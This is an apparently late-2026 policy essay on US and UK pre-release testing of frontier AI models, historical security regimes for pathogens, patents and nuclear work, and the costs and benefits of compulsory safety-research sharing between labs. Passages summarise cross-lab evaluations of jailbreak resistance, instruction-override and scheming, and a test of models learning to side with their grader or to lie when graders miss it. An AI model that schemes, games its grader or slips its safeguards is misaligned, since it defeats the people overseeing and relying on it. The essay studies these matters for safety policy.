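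The White House science office released 132 pages in September. The AI researcher Gary Marcus found nearly everything of interest blacked out, apart from the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that accompanied the refusal, which Protect Democracy has posted. It lists:

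- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a draft of the executive order from 24 May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority;
- 28 messages to labs, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The messages are the most revealing item. In August, Defense One could not establish whether the programme was fully operating, and an NSA official would not name the companies involved. But the index suggests that one part had been running since June, five weeks before the framework was finished. The government said it withheld the messages because the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. Officials therefore seem to have been deciding which of a lab's customers could use a model early, a decision worth a lot of money to the lab and the customers.

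According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the framework was likely to resemble evaluations already under way. The White House also told developers that the tests would not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a serious gap because testing before release matters most for these models. A lab that finds a problem in a closed model after release can change or withdraw it, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

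The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because attackers could use them to learn what officials fear. That reason applies to much less of the procedure. Officials could publish the deadlines, the confidentiality rules and how a lab can challenge a result without revealing the questions. Smaller labs have the most to gain from that, since Nolan reports that critics worry the officials behind the private rulebook are quietly deciding who gets a head start.

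### The NSA and CAISI

The order settled, at least for a while, a dispute between spy agencies and the Commerce Department over who should do the testing. They were at odds in May, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Both had a claim to the role. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April the NSA and CAISI already had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back because of its hacking ability, while CISA did not.

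The NSA knows more about hacking than any other American agency, but it also has its own uses for the models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wanted "access to all the models". Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency was using a version of Mythos to test the defences of military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A tester that hopes to use a model's hacking skills has less reason to want the lab to remove them. The terms of access should therefore state whether staff can keep using a model after the test.

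CAISI's public role shrank soon after the order. In June, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), also from June, refers to reports that CAISI was told to "cease" publication, which sounds more permanent than a pause.

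The administration has since renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). Without public reports, outsiders would struggle to tell whether political pressure had affected a test result.

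### Britain's place in the queue

UK AISI has sometimes had access to American models when much of the US government did not. In April, the NSA's British counterparts said they could use Mythos through the institute, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico apparently reported this first. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could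 withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

The administration soon changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American labs could again give UK AISI early access to their models, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In the meantime, UK AISI could not have required the labs to give it access.

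The American request had some basis, because if a new model can find flaws in American networks, officials have a reason to want those flaws fixed before more people get the model. But the two governments could test at the same time, and two teams with different methods would probably find more problems than one. If they test one after the other, the first team uses up part of the weeks before release, and the second is likely to run out of time.

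According to the same Reuters story, President Trump's new AI task force told developers on 9 October that they must report security incidents involving their models. Executive Order 14409 does not require this, so the task force would need another legal basis to punish a lab that failed to report an incident.

### Would independent assessors help?

The NSA director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no expert outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres are non-profit organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering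 Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on money from the labs they would assess. Illinois will require labs to hire auditors, who will be less independent because the labs will pay them. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would cost little and would let a company see why it had been turned down.

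The federation admits that an extra assessor adds time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities. The federation may be too optimistic about the time. If an assessor takes ten of the 30 days to check the NSA's work, the testers in the earlier illustration have 20 left and must run about 63 tasks at once instead of 42. The assessor could avoid this by checking the test method before a model arrives and then reviewing only the disputed results.

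Independence from the government is a harder problem. The Pentagon pays for much of these centres' work and has been in a legal fight with Anthropic for most of 2026. One candidate, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, works mainly for the NSA, so it would be checking its own sponsor. Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute would be a better choice, and an assessor that reported to Congress as well as the Pentagon would be better still.

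Assessors could not examine a model if the lab declined to submit it. To change that, Congress would have to pass one of the bills that would require testing before release.

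## What did security rules do to earlier research?

When the United States restricted research on dangerous pathogens to approved laboratories and people, the research continued but became slower and more expensive. Wartime secrecy orders on patents seem to have delayed later inventions by a few years and caused some small companies to stop working on the affected technologies. Both policies were meant to keep dangerous materials or knowledge from enemies and criminals, and counts of papers and patents can't show whether they succeeded.

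A law that sent risky AI models to secure testing facilities would also determine who could study them. A researcher who wanted to try the lie detector from the earlier example on such a model would first need permission to enter the facility.

### The rules for dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone, using a fake laboratory letterhead. No law prohibited him from having them, so he was guilty only of wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring laboratories to register before they shipped or received certain pathogens and toxins, called select agents.

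The law had a gap, as Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, explains. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) which laboratories held anthrax, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had neither sent nor received any since 1997 did not have to register. Congress passed stricter laws in 2001 and 2002. Under the current rules:

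- An institution must register before it possesses a select agent, and officials can inspect it.
- The FBI checks everyone who needs access for criminal convictions, drug use and other disqualifying facts. Until the check is complete, a cleared colleague must escort them.
- The laboratory must have suitable containment. Anthrax generally requires biosafety level 3 and Ebola requires level 4, the highest.
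- Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have also needed three physical barriers, intrusion alarms and continuing assessments of their staff.

The 2012 additions were a response to the FBI's conclusion that Bruce Ivins, who had worked at an Army laboratory for 30 years, had sent the anthrax letters. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules, oversaw 230 institutions and 8,902 people with clearance. It carried out 196 inspections and denied access to 18 people.

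### Fewer papers for the money

In 2010 Dias and colleagues, a team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, published the main attempt to measure the effect of the 2001 and 2002 laws. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, leaving out review articles and other work the rules did not affect, and divided the counts by research funding. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover. The averages come from Morse, and the last column is calculated from them.

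| Research on | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper rose by half without any new security rules. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would otherwise have followed the same trend, an anthrax paper ended up costing about 3.7 times as much as it would have, and an Ebola paper about 1.5 times as much.

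Even these smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft. Morse adds that they did not account for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal studies in high-containment laboratories. Funding also grew sharply after the 2001 attacks, and a sudden increase tends to produce fewer papers per dollar for a while because much of the money goes to buildings, equipment and training. Morse worked at the CDC and helped design the original rules, so he is not neutral, but these objections are sound.

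The total number of papers on both pathogens rose after 2002. More institutions took part, and new researchers entered the field, although many soon left. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that Casman said the laws inhibited collaboration with foreign scientists. The study found a decline in such collaboration only for anthrax, and only in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Joint papers with foreign scientists on Ebola increased. The rules therefore did not stop research that the government was willing to fund, but they may have greatly raised what it paid for each result.

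### Delays, departures and unclear standards

Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, told Grant that in 1998 she had waited about a month for clearance to enter a level 4 laboratory. By 2010, new staff had to wait six to nine months to enter even a level 3 laboratory for training. The Army adds its own requirements, so civilian laboratories may be faster. Executive Order 14409 gives AI testers at most 30 days, far less than a similar wait would take, so a secure testing facility would need staff who already had clearance.

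*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) collected accounts from universities, companies and public laboratories. FBI checks took one to a few months for US citizens and often much longer for foreigners. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they couldn't afford to pay people not yet allowed to do the work. One researcher spent up to a quarter of his time on administration.

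When the government added the SARS coronavirus to the list in 2012, many researchers studying it closed their programmes and moved to unregulated pathogens. A related coronavirus caused the COVID-19 pandemic less than eight years later. No one can know whether those researchers would have produced anything useful by then, but their departure shows how a security rule can drive people out of work meant to protect the public. Smaller fields often lacked the plentiful new money that anthrax research had to pay for compliance.

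Berger and colleagues found that the rules also led some laboratories to stop testing for dangerous pathogens classed as select agents, because they worried about paperwork, penalties and liability. Even a veterinary laboratory that is exempt from registration must document a select agent within seven days of finding it in a sample. A frontier lab might likewise avoid testing a model for dangerous abilities if a positive result would send the model to a government facility for months.

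Unclear standards made matters worse. In 2015 the Defense Department found that its laboratories had shipped anthrax samples that might still have been alive. New rules in 2017 required institutions to prove that their methods for killing select agents worked, but set no precise standard of proof. Safety committees responded by demanding extremely strong evidence or withholding approval. Nearly a year later, several virus laboratories still had no approved method. The work could cost from about $100,000 to several million dollars, which came out of research budgets.

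Berger and colleagues did not measure how common any of these problems were, and interviewees who disliked a rule had a reason to stress its costs. According to the interviews, small and medium-sized drug companies usually avoid some of these problems by hiring contract laboratories that already have the buildings, clearances and trained staff. The laboratories charge more to cover security, and the government ultimately pays because it funds most of this work. Small AI developers could use a shared testing facility in the same way.

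### Did the rules prevent anything?

The strongest evidence for the pathogen rules is that laboratories reported no thefts from 2004 to 2010, according to Morse, and none in 2024. The earlier period had one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the sample. A buyer like Harris would now have to register and pass an FBI check.

Thefts were probably rare before the rules too, so several years without one is weak evidence.

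**Illustration (invented figures).** Suppose that without the rules, thieves would steal a select agent once every 20 years on average.

- The chance of no theft in any one year would be about 95 percent.
- The chance of no theft in seven years would be about 70 percent.

A clean record from 2004 to 2010 would therefore be likely even if the rules had no effect. But preventing a single theft could outweigh the loss of a great many papers if it stopped an epidemic.

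Accident figures are even harder to interpret. Laboratories reported 639 possible releases from 2004 to 2010, about 91 a year, and 273 in 2024. None of those in 2024 caused illness or spread outside a laboratory. The increase may only reflect better reporting.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found large gaps in the evidence. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) noted that nobody had evaluated the cost or effectiveness of programmes that check whether staff are reliable. In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), GAO could not determine how many times laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely between 2003 and 2015.

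Oversight also had weaknesses. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that safety lapses continued and that the agencies running the programme owned some of the laboratories it regulated. Some experts worried that inspectors might not be focusing on the riskiest work. The agencies later arranged to inspect each other's laboratories and to schedule inspections by risk. Britain had avoided the conflict of interest by giving oversight to an independent health and safety agency.

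The rules also do little about pathogens that people can collect outdoors. Wilkie's *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* describes how clearance requirements halted work on an Arizona epidemic of valley fever, a lung disease. The fungus that causes it lives in the soil there, so a terrorist with some training could collect it instead of stealing it from a laboratory. The government has since removed the fungus from the select-agent list. Restrictions on an AI model would have the same weakness if anyone could download a similar one.

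Researchers mostly accepted the need for rules. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators said the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part. They complained mainly about how the rules worked.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

Pathogen rules restrict access to materials, but scientists can usually still publish their results. During the Second World War, the US patent office went further and ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, including work on radar, codes and synthetic rubber. The orders covered about one patent application in 25. Inventors could not appeal, and they needed permission to tell anyone about their inventions. On 30 November 1945, the government cancelled nearly all the remaining orders.

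Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to measure how secrecy affected later inventions. He compared secret inventions from early in the war, which stayed secret for years, with those from 1945, which stayed secret for months. He measured each group against other patents from the same year and field. Comparing secret patents only with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials had picked unusually important inventions to keep secret.

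Among companies without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference was largest for citations in patents filed three or four years afterwards, then faded. Longer secrecy therefore seems to have reduced follow-on invention for a few years, but not permanently. Companies' citations of their own secret patents did not follow this pattern, as one would expect, since they already knew what those patents contained.

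Gross found no detectable loss for companies that did have research contracts, perhaps partly because they could ask permission to show secret inventions to trusted military suppliers. If so, a lab that had to keep a dangerous safety method secret could preserve much of the method's value by sharing it with other vetted labs.

Companies with a high share of patent applications under secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without government research contracts accounted for most of the effect. Gross thinks it more likely that these companies cut their research than that they kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, because a switch to trade secrets should have been more common among large companies.

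The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Secrecy did achieve its immediate aim. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books and other patents until 1945, when the secrecy orders ended. This is better evidence of success than exists for the pathogen rules, but it shows only that the inventions stayed out of print, not that spies failed to steal them.

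Neither Gross's companies nor the pathogen researchers were mainly trying to make the restricted technology safer. The military may lose an advantage if secrecy delays a new kind of radar, but if it delays a better lie detector for AI models while labs keep releasing them, the public faces the danger for longer.

### Nuclear secrecy and the Windscale fire

According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was the first American statute to restrict the spread of information. The act continued the strict secrecy of the wartime bomb project and ended technical cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the project.

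Britain then built two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, to make plutonium for bombs. Their cores contained graphite, which stores energy when neutrons strike it and can later release that energy as heat. The scientists at Windscale did not expect this to happen in their reactors, according to Sky History. Once they noticed it, they heated the cores regularly to release the energy safely. In October 1957 one of the reactors caught fire.

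Secrecy at best partly explains the fire. American help might have led to a safer design, but by 1957 the operators knew about the stored energy and had a procedure for dealing with it. They had also modified the reactors to make tritium for hydrogen bombs, which the original design had not allowed for. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) suggests that excess heat in the graphite and human error in fighting the fire were major contributors to the risk.

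In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) controlled nuclear secrets, made bomb material and promoted nuclear power. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) explains that it was also the main agency responsible for civilian nuclear safety until 1975. Companies that wanted to build reactors had to ask the AEC for access to useful classified information. A history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over as regulator, concludes that the AEC put its military and promotional work first and gradually lost public confidence in its safety programme.

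*The cult of the atom*, a critical history based on the Atomic Energy Commission's own papers, argues that by the late 1950s the commission was acquiring frightening data about reactor hazards but decided to press ahead with larger reactors anyway. On this account, officials had the safety knowledge they needed, and secrecy mattered because it kept the data from outsiders who might have objected. The NSA both tests AI models and uses them, so it could also be tempted to press ahead and keep the hazards secret.

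## Would compulsory sharing help or harm AI safety work?

Requiring labs to share safety research would probably help with tests and warnings about flaws, because rivals can use these without learning much about how the discoverer builds its models. It could do harm with findings that also help rivals build more capable models. Most alignment methods fall in between, and the effect of sharing them depends on how much research labs would stop doing and how many methods would have spread without the requirement. Nobody has measured either, but what labs have shared and withheld in voluntary exchanges gives some idea.

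### What labs have exchanged voluntarily

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI found that:

- The Claude models were slightly better than OpenAI's best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.
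- OpenAI's o3 was generally better at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards.
- On questions that tend to produce false answers, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up.
- On tests of scheming, which look for models that secretly work against the people using them, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

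These rankings are weak evidence about which models are safer. OpenAI knew its own models better, and some of its tests reused attacks that its staff had developed against those models, which may have made Claude look safer by comparison. In one jailbreak test, errors by an automatic grader placed Claude below o3, though the two performed about equally well.

Exchanging tests was probably more useful than the scores. Anthropic's tests mostly pointed to weaknesses that OpenAI was already working on, but some covered subjects OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing. OpenAI also found its own tests fairly easy to run on another company's models.

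The exercise left out unreleased models. OpenAI also had only API access to Claude, which is not enough to run a lie detector like the one in the earlier example.

Government testers have had deeper access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute found them using model versions with some guardrails removed, prototypes, and the reasoning of the models that watch for misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access to the company's systems at several stages of development.

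The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had a reason to stress the successes, but a repaired flaw is stronger evidence of benefit than a test score. The repairs were made only to one company's products, and another lab with a similar agent might have the same flaws without knowing it. A sharing duty could require a warning to other labs once the first one has fixed the problem.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some safety information. All of them signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the forum has used the arrangement to develop test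 data on biological and cyber risks. The update gives no figures for how much members exchanged or how many problems they fixed as a result.

This arrangement has two obvious gaps. The first is that xAI isn't a member of the forum. Meserole (2026), the forum's director, told Congress in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. The second gap is that the three categories don't clearly cover alignment research. A lab could report its model's lying as a vulnerability without sharing its method for detecting the lies.

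Staff from different labs have also done research together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has four authors from Apollo, an AI safety organisation, and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, another safety group. It offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned high scores. For example, if a grader can't spot lies and dishonest answers score higher on average, training will tend to make the model lie more.

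The framework, which was tested on several training set-ups, predicts that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as figuring out what the grader rewards. A developer who knows which pressure produces a bad trait can change the training, which may be more reliable than removing the trait afterwards.

A theory like this is about the easiest kind of safety research to share, because each lab can apply it to its own training data without showing that data to anyone. Part of the idea was already public, since *Physics of RL* had used a simplified mathematical model to reach a similar hypothesis about varied training. The paper is also more a collaboration between individuals than between companies, as Apollo states that the wider research agenda is its own and may not reflect the views of the other authors' employers.

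### Do safety methods spread by themselves?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that good safety work spreads through publication and competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026). Other companies can adopt a safety method once its inventor publishes it, and they have a reason to if it helps them hire. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen these conversations from only one side, and his company benefits from the story, but the mechanism is plausible.

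He wants Congress to regulate frontier labs, and his outline for a law has five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. None of the five is about sharing research between labs.

The best example in his favour is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The explainer *Reinforcement Learning 101* says every frontier lab was using this alignment method within a year of OpenAI's 2022 paper on it. But labs had a commercial reason to adopt it, because it also makes models more useful. A method that makes a model more honest but slightly less pleasant to use might spread much more slowly.

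Published research also leaves out material that other researchers need. In 2026 OpenAI published a method that uses realistic scenarios to train models in traits such as truthfulness, but it did not publish the scenarios or the training data. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce the method with their own scenarios and data. They succeeded on OpenAI's own GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. A duty to share the data might have led to better results, although the method may simply work less well on some models.

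A published test was easier to reuse. Apollo and OpenAI had developed a test of whether training teaches a model to please its grader. They took versions of a model from different stages of training, taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and another authority wanted something else, and recorded which it sided with. OpenAI's later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), by someone taking a training course, applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model with thorough documentation, and did not find the effect. This was possible only because Olmo's developers had published versions of the model from before and after the relevant training.

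A safety method can fail to spread because its inventor withholds something essential, which a duty to share could fix. It can also fail to spread because rivals have everything they need but don't bother to use it, since it costs money and customers won't notice. A duty to share doesn't address that second problem, so a government that wanted every lab to use a lie detector would have to require its use.

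### Would labs do less safety research?

Unlike most companies in the patent licensing studies, labs under a permanent duty to share would know in advance that rivals would get their next method too.

How much compulsory sharing would discourage labs depends on why they do the research. A lab that needs a lie detector to check its own model will still need one if four rivals get a copy. Much of the safety work described above was intended for publication, so labs would lose little by having to share it. They would have less incentive to develop a method if they wanted it mainly because customers will pay extra for a reliable model that nobody else can offer.

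Amodei's recruits could choose Anthropic for a responsible practice because other companies didn't have it. If the law made every lab publish its safety methods, publishing would no longer set one lab apart, and the hiring advantage would shrink. A lab could still earn a reputation for better research if recipients knew which lab had developed a method.

Labs could also continue the research but call it product development. Officials would then see fewer safety methods even if the labs' scientists were doing the same work as before.

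### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Capability spillover is a stronger objection, and the clearest case comes from an assessment that Anthropic agreed to voluntarily. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because faster model improvement leaves people less time to notice that something has gone wrong. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

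METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speedup fell to 1.4 times, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

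The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and that METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers".

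*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from speeding up further. A government would badly want that analysis because it bears on how much time is left to prepare. A rival lab would want it just as much, because knowing what does and doesn't hold Anthropic back would help the rival decide where to put its own people and computers.

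Anthropic's reason is believable for this kind of material, but it does not distinguish between helping a weaker lab catch up and speeding up the most advanced AI. Only the second is clearly a reason for the public to accept the secrecy, and outsiders can't tell from the published text which one Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic also chose the redactions itself and had a commercial interest in making them.

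The acceleration makes spillover more harmful. Suppose a shared secret saves a rival three months of work. If the rival is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it used to, those three months equal almost six months of progress at the old rate.

METR also let OpenAI redact details from its earlier evaluation of GPT-5, in 2025, but Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions didn't affect the conclusions. The GPT-5 evaluation was about one model's abilities, while the later assessment was about how a company does its research, so the difference doesn't prove that labs have become more secretive. It does suggest that spillover depends heavily on the subject. An account of how to build a lie detector would give away much less than internal data on which kinds of training are working best.

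Anthropic's objection also applies to publication and to sharing with rivals, but it is much weaker against confidential disclosure to the state. METR saw the evidence without passing it to Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the full assessment without rival labs seeing it, unless someone leaked it or a committee published it.

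### The cost in staff time

METR spent about 27 person-weeks of full-time work at Anthropic to answer one question about the company. That figure excludes the time Anthropic's employees spent collecting data, giving interviews and deciding what to redact.

OpenAI's work with UK AISI was demanding in a different way. From May to August 2025 the two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special versions of its systems for the institute to test. OpenAI judged the effort worthwhile and thinks ongoing collaboration can produce more than a single test before release. But a lab required to do the same for four competitors would need a much larger team.

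Explaining a new safety method usually takes time from the people who would otherwise be working on the next one. Sharing test questions that run over an API should take far less time. Sharing code is harder, because a lab would have to separate it from its internal systems before anyone else could run it, and then answer questions when it failed on a different model.

### What people stop writing down

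In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in a private version. The company's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but it added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

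In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a cause for concern that readers of the public report would have been less likely to suspect.

If Anthropic had expected rivals to receive the private version, it might well have written it as carefully as the public one. METR and Anthropic's own managers would then have lost the more candid estimate. Nobody has shown that this happens in AI labs, and it would be hard to show because researchers would need evidence of what labs chose not to write. But the difference between the two versions is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

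But there is some evidence that outside readers also make records better. When METR (2026) confidentially reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", an error that might otherwise have stayed in the report. METR also considered the survey too small and its questions too crude to reveal much about the risk. It still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

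The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that labs need clearer legal protections before they will share more. An industry body would be expected to want such protections, but the experience of pilots and nuclear operators supports the argument. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that lawyers and press officers may be more willing to approve sharing sensitive research with other labs than with the public, because the risk of bad publicity is lower. This reasoning applies better to embarrassing findings than to valuable ones. A lab may not mind if a rival learns that its model lied, but METR's redactions concerned information that Anthropic specifically did not want rivals to have.

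### How much harm would cancel the benefit?

The earlier example with five labs was about whether anyone would pay to develop a safety method. A similar calculation shows how much labs' research could fall before a sharing duty left everyone worse off.

In this example with invented figures, each of five labs gains one unit of benefit from every safety method it has. The lab that invents a method always has it, and some fraction of the other four also receive it.

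- Without a duty, 30 percent of the others receive it, which is 1.2 labs on average. The method is worth 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 in total.
- With a duty, 80 percent receive it, or 3.2 labs on average. The method is worth 1 + 3.2 = 4.2.
- If the labs used to invent 100 methods, those were worth 220. With the duty, about 52 methods are worth the same. Output could therefore fall by about 48 percent before the duty did harm.

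If each copy passed on also does 0.5 of damage, because it helps its recipient build a more capable model, the total value of a method rises only from 1.6 to 2.6. Output can then fall by about 38 percent before that gain is lost. Other assumptions change these results a lot.

| Assumption | Value per method without the duty | Value per method with it | Fall in output that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
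| No spillover | 2.2 | 4.2 | 48% |
| Spillover costs 0.5 per copy | 1.6 | 2.6 | 38% |
| The same, but labs write such vague accounts that only 50 percent get a usable method | 1.6 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Spillover costs 0.5, but 60 percent would have received the method anyway | 2.2 | 2.6 | 15% |
| Spillover costs 1 per copy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |

Amodei's argument matters here because the more safety methods spread without a duty to share them, the less a duty can add, and the smaller the loss of research that would cancel its benefit. Guarded records also reduce what a duty adds, since a rival gains nothing from an empty description. Time spent on paperwork reduces research output directly. If paperwork took a quarter of safety researchers' time, the most that one researcher reported under the pathogen rules, the duty in the second row would still do some good, but the gain would disappear if weaker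 incentives cut the remaining output by another 18 percent.

None of these numbers comes from measurements of AI labs. Nobody has counted how many safety methods reach other labs, and counting would be difficult because, as Samyani and Jozdien found, the same published method can work well on one model and poorly on others. The nearest evidence on research output comes from patents. Compulsory licensing was generally followed by more invention, but a draft study of New Deal patent pools found 16 percent less. A fall of that size would leave most of the benefit in the second row but slightly exceed the benefit in the fourth.

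Spillover matters most, because once a shared copy does as much damage as good, no amount of extra research can make sharing it worthwhile. METR measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models, not how much the redacted evidence would have helped a competitor. The labs' own researchers are best placed to estimate that, but their employers have an interest in a high estimate. Spillover also varies so much between a set of test questions and a lab's training data that an average would be a poor guide to either. If labs had to share both on the same terms, the harm from sharing training data could cancel out the benefit of sharing test questions.

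## How could a new requirement be written?

Bills in Congress would require frontier labs to disclose more about their models or submit them for testing. Neither of the two main bills would require a lab to give safety research to a competitor, and neither would the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly requested. Lawmakers who wanted such a requirement would have to decide what counts as safety research, who may receive it and who pays.

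### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

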